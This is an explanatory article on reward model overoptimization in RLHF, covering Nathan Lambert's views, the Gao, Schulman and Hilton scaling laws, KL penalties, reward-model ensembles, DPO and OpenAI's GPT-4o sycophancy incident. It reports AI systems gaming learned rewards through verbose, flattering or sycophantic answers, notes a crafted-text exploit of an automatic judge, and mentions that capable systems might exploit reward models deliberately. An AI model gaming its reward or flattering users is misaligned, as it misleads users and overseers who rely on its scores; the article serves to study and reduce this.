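# Tracking Reward Model Overoptimization During RLHF Training

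## What is reward model overoptimization, and why does Nathan Lambert warn about it?

Reward model overoptimization is a failure in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, a developer trains a language model to raise a learned score that stands in for the quality of its answers. The answers improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the score keeps rising, so a developer watching the score can easily miss the decline. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects and a textbook on RLHF, has discussed the problem repeatedly since 2023. He thinks that RLHF can never fully escape it and that the field measures it badly.

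### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from comparisons because most people can say which of two answers they like better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. One answer is the single word "Paris." The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. Lambert's imagined labeler picks the longer answer.

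In the second step, the developer uses a large set of these choices to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices labelers made. If the longer Paris answer scores two points above the shorter one, the formula gives an 88% chance that a labeler prefers it. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score of five means nothing by itself. Each score combines accuracy, tone, length and formatting into one number.

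The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, called the policy, writes answers to prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce the answers that scored well. This loop runs many times without a person reading each answer. If labelers tended to pick longer answers, the policy will learn to write longer ones, even for questions that need only a short answer.

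### Proxy reward, KL divergence and the turn for the worse

The reward model's score is a proxy reward. Developers train the chatbot to raise it, hoping that real quality will rise too. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even a nearly perfect reward model gives a score that is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users.

Developers therefore try to keep the policy from wandering too far in pursuit of the score. The standard tool is a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model:

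$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

In this formula, x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. To estimate the KL divergence, the developer samples answers from the policy, computes the log-probability of each one under both models, and averages the differences. An answer that is four times as likely under the policy as under the starting model contributes log 4, or about 1.39. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The training reward is the reward model's score minus a constant times the KL divergence. Practitioners watch the KL curve during a run, and Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that a very large value usually points to a bug or a broken model. A moderate value is harder to interpret because KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed,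 not whether the change was helpful.

Lambert takes his definition of overoptimization from a talk that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave at a machine learning conference in 2023. Lambert's Interconnects post about the talk, *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, quotes Schulman's definition: optimizing the proxy "causes the true objective to get better, then get worse". Schulman, Leo Gao and Jacob Hilton had measured this pattern in simulation the year before. Lambert's book connects the idea to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The law is often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, overoptimization can produce a verbose, confident answer that scores well without helping, or a rare word repeated over and over because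 a quirk of the reward model gives it a high score.

### Why this is not overfitting

Overfitting is a more familiar failure than overoptimization. A model memorizes its training examples, so its accuracy keeps rising on those examples but falls on new ones. The usual remedy is to hold some data back and test on it, which works because the training and test data measure the same task.

Lambert's book explains that during overoptimization, the policy gets better at what the reward model scores. This improvement carries over to new prompts, and Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* that the reward model's scores also rise on validation data. A developer who grades answers to held-out prompts with the same reward model will therefore see those scores rise too. Detecting overoptimization requires a different measure because the problem is in the reward model rather than the choice of prompts.

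Overoptimization is a little harder to separate from ordinary overfitting when the overfitting happens in the reward model. Following Schulman, Lambert's sources of error include the reward model's inability to fit human preferences perfectly, its overfitting of its training comparisons, and a policy that trains too hard against it. Overfitting during reward model training can therefore create flaws that the policy later exploits.

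### Lambert's position

According to Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert built RewardBench, the first evaluation of reward models, and helped lead the post-training of the open Tülu 3 and Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Post-training is all the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. He left Ai2 in 2026 and now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open AI research, according to Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*.

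Lambert had already made most of the argument in his 2023 post. He wrote that chatbots have no good reward function, so RLHF optimizes only a proxy. He was wary of using KL divergence as the main gauge of overoptimization, calling it "a proxy measurement tool on top of the proxy training objective". He was also frustrated that public research relied on simulated reward models.

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the underlying problem objective mismatch. The term comes from an older branch of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict its surroundings and then plans with those predictions; better predictions do not always produce better plans. In RLHF, the reward model learns to agree with labelers, the policy learns to score highly on the reward model, and separate evaluations test the finished model. Progress on one of these objectives does not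 guarantee progress on the others. Lambert and Calandra blame the common engineering assumption that a model is improving as long as its reward is increasing, evaluations that cover only part of how people use the model, and the assumption that a reward model is a suitable training target at all. They add that teams spend extra computing power looking for stable runs with rising reward, which makes a mismatch more likely. That seems right, since it means selecting runs by the same reward whose reliability is in question. *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper, and it calls for measuring the correlation between reward and downstream evaluations but does not measure it.

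The paper also notes that reward models often top out at 60–75% agreement with human choices on held-out comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Lambert's 2026 lectures call reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because accuracy stands in for the reward model's value as a training target, and the reward model stands in for what people want. A reward model can do well on a fixed list of comparisons and still give absurdly high scores to some kind of text that the list doesn't contain, and reinforcement learning is good at finding that text.

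Lambert makes his strongest statement in Chapter 14 of the book, where he calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF" because the reward is itself a learned model. This argument supports the claim that enough optimization will break any learned proxy, but it does not show that every run reaches that point. The same chapter lists ways to reduce the damage, including a higher KL penalty, larger policies and groups of reward models used together. Lambert also limits the claim to learned rewards. In Lecture 10 he calls verifiable rewards, such as a unit test or a known answer, "much less prone to overoptimization", but his writing on OpenAI's o3 and the GPT-4o sycophancy incident shows that he still worried about the problem after the early chatbots.

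Lambert has changed his mind about some of the symptoms. In 2023 he and Calandra treated refusals, such as Llama 2's refusal to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, as a sign of trouble in RLHF. In his book, he now writes that it is inaccurate to blame the training method for such behavior, and he points to the guidelines for the training data and to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a deployed model. Odd behavior in a finished model is therefore weak evidence of overoptimization unless someone measured quality during training.

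### The chattiness paradox

Quality was also hard to measure. In *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 Interconnects post, Lambert described what he called the chattiness paradox. Preference training (RLHF and related methods that learn from comparisons) was sharply raising scores on automatic chat tests, but not proportionally on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Done carefully, the training made models better and more pleasant to use, but many groups took it "way too far" and published scores he considered meaningless.

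The central test was AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions. For each one, a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares the new model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the new model's win rate. Lambert's main example is *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). The paper reported that a model with 7 billion parameters, small even then, outscored older versions of GPT-4, though it won only 34.4% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo. Besides judging the test, GPT-4 Turbo had rated the training answers and written the reference answers that the small model learned from. Because there was no separate reward model, this case is closely related to reward model overoptimization but is not a pure example of it.

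In the same experiments, the average answer grew from 1,174 to 2,683 characters. Between the second and sixth rounds of training, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 16.9% to 34.4%, while the score on MT-Bench, a second chat test, fell from 7.42 to 6.97 out of 10, barely above the model's starting score of 6.88. This looks a lot like a proxy diverging from quality, although MT-Bench has only 80 questions and Rosset and colleagues trusted AlpacaEval more. In a smaller run, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, even as the average over six reasoning and knowledge tests rose slightly. Rosset and colleagues acknowledged the length problem and called the early jump "wasted computation optimizing towards a spurious signal".

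In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much length affects win rate by asking the baseline model for concise answers and then for detailed ones. Without any training, its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. Their correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then recomputes the win rate with the length difference set to zero. This changed the two win rates to 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

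The correction changes the comparison with GPT-4 considerably:

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model (Rosset and colleagues) | 34.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 22.1% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 15.8% | 30.2% |

The model's wide lead over both older versions shrinks to a narrow lead over one, and it falls slightly behind the other. This is still implausibly good for a model of that size, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

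The judge may explain part of the rest. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, repeated the method on newer models, and an 8-billion-parameter model again overtook a much larger one, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, on AlpacaEval. They cite later findings that judges favor models trained on data from a related model, and that a program that always returns the same specially crafted text can reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. Their own results suggest, however, that favoritism does not explain all of the gain. In single runs where an open model replaced GPT-4o as the annotator but GPT-4o still judged, 62% of the length-controlled gain against GPT-4o remained in one model family and 82% in the other.

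In 2024, Lambert argued that no training of this kind could make a 7-billion-parameter model actually beat GPT-4. He pointed to the lack of sustained use of such models, but offered no direct test of this one. An appendix to his *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* now words the claim more carefully, in terms of "comprehensive benchmarks", and retitles the paradox "The Chattiness Balance". Human votes aren't a reliable measure either. In Lecture 9, Lambert recalls that Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025 with second place on Chatbot Arena, earned by an unreleased variant that gave long, enthusiastic, emoji-laden answers. The model Meta released ranked far lower.

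People often do like longer answers, so a longer answer isn't necessarily worse. Lambert's example of handling this trade-off well is Starling Beta, a 2024 model whose answers grew longer while it climbed ten places on Chatbot Arena. In a later example, Ai2's Olmo 3 team passed over the saved versions of its model with the highest model-judged chat scores and released one that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning.

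## What did Gao, Schulman and Hilton measure?

Tracking overoptimization directly would require people to judge a policy's answers repeatedly during training, which costs too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized policies against the smaller models, and measured how the large model's scores changed.

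### A simulated judge

The large model, which they called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. It came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts, and the gold model scored both. The higher-scoring answer always counted as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% for validation.

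They used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In most experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human-written demonstrations. The researchers optimized it against one proxy at a time, then scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

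Gao, Schulman and Hilton used two optimization methods. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy.

Keeping only the winner still changes which answers come out, so best-of-n also has a KL divergence from the starting policy. To calculate it, rank every possible answer to a prompt by proxy score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n tends to land near the top, with probability density $nu^{n-1}$ at rank u. The KL divergence is the average log of the ratio between the two densities:

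$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. Best-of-4 is 0.64 nats from the starting policy, and best-of-1,000 is about 5.9. For comparison, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a simpler procedure that keeps drawing answers until one falls in a chosen subset. Its KL divergence is minus the log of the subset's probability, so accepting only the top 1% of answers gives a divergence of 4.6 nats.

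The best-of-n formula assumes that the same answer almost never comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, not its exact value. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close for long answers, but the 2022 experiments probably overstate how far best-of-n moved from the original model on prompts with short, predictable answers.

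### The two laws

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. They found one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gold reward. The constant α describes how much the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and β describes how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method, so an α from one formula can't be used in the other.

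The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives a peak at d = α/2β. For RL the slope is α − β log d − β, so

$$\log d = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1, \qquad d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Take invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for an RL run. The peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The gold reward then develops as follows:

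| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.42 |

At 148 nats, the policy's gold score is back to where it started, and beyond that it is lower. But the top of the curve is quite flat. Under the RL law, stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses about 5% of the peak gain and stopping at double loses about 8%, whatever the values of α and β. A developer can therefore miss the exact peak without much harm, but needs to notice the decline before it has gone far.

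The researchers chose the best-of-n law after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They also fitted the RL law to the early part of each run and extended it to the rest, but they had already seen the later data when they picked the formula. The RL law's slope is also infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the very start of training. Alternatives without this flaw predicted the later data worse or needed an extra constant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the RL formula to win rates from methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

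Gao and colleagues did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It kept rising, roughly in line with d, but simple fits predicted its later values poorly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton offered an explanation for α and β. Part of a reward model's error is ordinary noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. Such noise lowers α by making the gold reward rise more slowly, but it cannot make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall, and most of β, to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as much longer ones.

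### What delays the decline

Larger reward models were more resistant to overoptimization. In the RL experiments, Gao and colleagues could use one value of α for every reward model size, while β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. The formula for the peak's position has β inside an exponential, so small decreases in β move the peak a long way. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55.

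Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did. Reward models with the same validation loss also seemed to hold up about equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss through size or data. The researchers call the evidence for this weak, but if the pattern holds, validation loss would give a useful warning of overoptimization before a run begins.

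Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the best gold reward each proxy allowed. This reward grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises the square root of log M by only 41%. The fit was excellent (an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), although plain log M did almost as well at 0.990. Their theory also implies that a developer should let the KL divergence grow only in proportion to log M. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates RL, but did not train a policy.

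Gao and colleagues compared policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but gold scores for both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Lambert favors larger policies because they can gain reward while moving less. The 6-billion-parameter policy did move less per training step, but that means only that it would take longer to reach the KL divergence at which both peaked.

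### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar gold reward, about ten times as much by Lambert's estimate. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows only with log n, so reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion answers per prompt. Each RL step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

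Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence can measure optimization within one method but not across methods. A KL divergence of 20 nats can mean mild optimization in one method and extreme optimization in another. Changes unrelated to the reward can also increase a policy's KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behavior. RL and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. RL at first needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it then reached a higher gold peak.

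### Retraining the reward model

If the trouble comes from unfamiliar answers, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they worked out what their law predicts. Split a total distance d into k rounds of d/k each, with a new reward model for every round. The gains add up to

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

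The extra gain is βd log k. With the invented values above, four rounds over the same total distance would raise the gold reward from 0.90 to about 2.14. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances in d add up. It also can't hold for very large k, because each round would then cover a short distance, where the law breaks down. In this model, retraining does nothing about the ordinary noise that lowers α.

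Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over four rounds, but improvements began to level off after the third. Their most reliable method pooled all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the original model each round.

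That recipe does not match the calculation, in which each round starts from the previous round's policy. When Wolf and colleagues carried the policy forward, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. But their rounds were long enough to do serious damage, whereas the formula assumes that retraining comes early. The experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to repair an overoptimized policy than of the gain from frequent retraining.

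### What does a KL penalty achieve?

In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty, which Lambert calls "the main lever in practice" against overoptimization, had about the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the KL divergence level off sooner, but at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty.

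The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so the researchers turned it off in all their other RL experiments.

This finding is compatible with calling the penalty the main tool, because early stopping is still valuable. It is harder to reconcile with Lambert's claim in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book, that a higher penalty "will reduce over-optimization at a given KL distance". In the 2022 experiments, a higher penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not change the reward available at each distance. Choosing the penalty's strength therefore poses the same problem as choosing when to stop, and neither choice can be made from the proxy score.

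Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. They mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO itself also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

Later results suggest that the penalty can do more than stop a run early. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained chat models of three sizes and applied early stopping to all of them, with and without a penalty. If the penalty were only a substitute for early stopping, the results should have been about equal. Instead, the penalized models had higher win rates against reference answers:

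| Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% |

This does not refute the 2022 finding, because Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty for each size and did not compare the models at equal KL divergence. Their stopping rule may also have missed the best stopping point in the unpenalized runs. In a separate summarization experiment with a gold model, they periodically replaced the penalty's reference model with the current policy. This worked better than every fixed penalty strength they tried, so the ordinary penalty was not producing the best results possible with that reward model.

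How much a penalty helps also depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. When a small language model judged a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's answers to grade-school math problems, accuracy collapsed to 1.9% without a penalty and reached 55.5% with one. When a rule checked the answers instead, the penalty barely changed that policy's accuracy, and it lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. Lambert describes a similar trade-off in TMax, a recipe he helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version has no penalty.

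A more basic objection is that the penalty measures distance from the starting policy, when the problem is answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that restricting the set of policies doesn't fix the flaws in the reward being maximized. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a KL penalty kept the gold reward rising near the starting policy, but the reward declined at larger distances. A method that estimated which answers the reward model's training data covered avoided that decline.

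### Limits of the experiment

Gao and colleagues took all their measurements in one setting, the InstructGPT prompts and models, although they saw similar-looking curves in a question-answering project called WebGPT. The gold and proxy models also all used the GPT-3 architecture. If models with the same architecture make similar mistakes, the gold scores may not have reflected some flaws that a human judge would catch.

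One of the paper's own examples makes the problem plain. The prompt is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy picked these answers:

| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
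| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly scores the pothole higher than the sponge. The gold score also falls and then rises again, so the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

Even if the simulation imitated human labelers perfectly, it would leave out another source of error, the gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want. The researchers mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Labelers rewarded the appearance, so no measurement against their labels would have revealed the mistake. Real RLHF has this problem as well as the one in the simulation.

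Finally, the policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They learned to produce outputs that it overrated because training reinforced whatever scored well. Gao and colleagues thought it plausible that more capable systems would one day exploit a reward model on purpose, and they cautioned that their laws might then no longer hold.

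## Does it happen outside the simulation?

In his 2023 Interconnects post, Lambert doubted how much could be learned about real systems from a simulation. He complained that the simulated reward models in public research would never be as good as the ones behind GPT-4 and Claude. He also reported, with surprise, that Schulman was "pretty convinced" by the scaling laws.

If Lambert is right about quality, the simulation probably exaggerates the problem for a large company, since bigger reward models with more training data withstood more optimization in the 2022 experiments. But a simulated judge can also hide the problem if it makes the same errors as the proxy. Settling the question requires independent judgments, ideally from people.

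### What human judges saw

People had already seen the decline two years before the simulation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They used ordinary RLHF, with PPO and a KL penalty. Hired labelers compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers released 64,832 of these comparisons.

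To see what happens under heavier optimization, they trained policies with a range of KL penalties against an earlier version of their reward model. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' approval fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with their preferences.

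This is the pattern in Schulman's definition, and because people supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgments, it shows that overoptimization isn't just an artifact of simulated judges. The result doesn't confirm the 2022 formulas, though. The experiment covered one task and one outdated reward model, and each point came from a separate policy, so it didn't track a single run improving and then getting worse.

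Human judges also need checking. In an earlier project, labelers had given high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring agreement. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The policies had also learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rate against the human-written summaries by about 5%, but the larger policy still won about 65% of the time.

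### More realistic simulations

Most later researchers kept a gold model as the simulated judge and made other parts of the setup more realistic. The gold model's labels in the 2022 experiments were always consistent, whereas human labelers often disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues simulated this disagreement by reversing 25% of the gold model's choices at random. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, taken from AlpacaFarm, an open framework for simulating RLHF.

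Single reward models overoptimized with and without the noise. Coste and colleagues then trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and tried three ways of combining their scores. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose four of the five models give an odd answer a score of 1 and the fifth wrongly gives it 6, while all five give an ordinary answer 1.5.

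| Combined score | Odd answer | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Unlike the other two rules, averaging lets one faulty model decide the outcome. As expected, in best-of-n sampling with noisy labels and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious rules did not. All three rules outperformed single reward models, by up to about 75%. With PPO, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced performance.

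Random noise is an easier test than real human error because it doesn't favor any particular kind of answer. If the gold model always prefers one answer, reversing a quarter of the labels reduces that preference from 100% to 75%. Real labelers share biases, such as a taste for long or agreeable answers. Five reward models trained on the same labels would all learn that taste, so their agreement wouldn't reveal the problem. The experiment therefore supports using several reward models to guard against accidental errors, but it provides little evidence about errors that labelers share.

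Wolf and colleagues' 2025 study of repeated RLHF used the same AlpacaFarm judge, so it tests the gain predicted in 2022 only in simulation. In each round, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 PPO steps, repeating most setups with eight random seeds. The first-round policy's gold score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at high KL.

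This was true even when the reward model learned only from the latest round's comparisons, which were no more numerous than the first round's, so fresh comparisons on the policy's current answers helped even without more data. Pooling all the rounds had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. Because the successful policies restarted each round, the results support the direction of the 2022 prediction but not its size. A little overoptimization remained after four rounds in every variant. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, and found that they moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round. The average scores can therefore be close even when proxy and gold scores differ among the highest-scoring answers.

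### Overoptimization without a reward model

If the fault lay only in having a separate reward model, then removing it should help. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by training the policy on the comparisons themselves. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the reward model's score with a quantity computed from the policy:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

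Here β sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the starting model. It is unrelated to the β in the 2022 laws. In the 2023 post, Lambert wondered whether optimizing a proxy more directly might itself hurt performance, and he expected scaling laws for DPO to provide "a crucial data point".

For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO and two similar methods. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Quality often began to fall before a model had gone through its training data once.

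The formula suggests how this can happen. Only the difference between the two terms counts, so training can succeed while making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability goes to other answers, including ones that no labeler has compared. DPO removes the separate reward model but still learns from a limited set of comparisons. However, this study used GPT-4 as the judge, which replaces one model judge with another, and GPT-4 has its own bias toward long answers.

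### The GPT-4o incident

The clearest public account of a related failure in a commercial product concerns GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model strikingly sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first statement, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

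OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, so the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse.

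The company's tests gave little warning:

- Offline evaluations, which use prepared questions to test skills such as math, coding and chat, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small group of users before release, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.
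- OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' unease. It released it because users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Lecture 9 of Lambert's course, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, gives the example of a user who felt like both "god" and a "prophet", to whom the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since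 promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release.

The incident shows that several good measurements can fail together. OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so this check on the new model partly repeated one of the rewards used to train it. A model that had learned to please users would do well on these tests. The testers' vague discomfort was more informative because it did not come from the reward.

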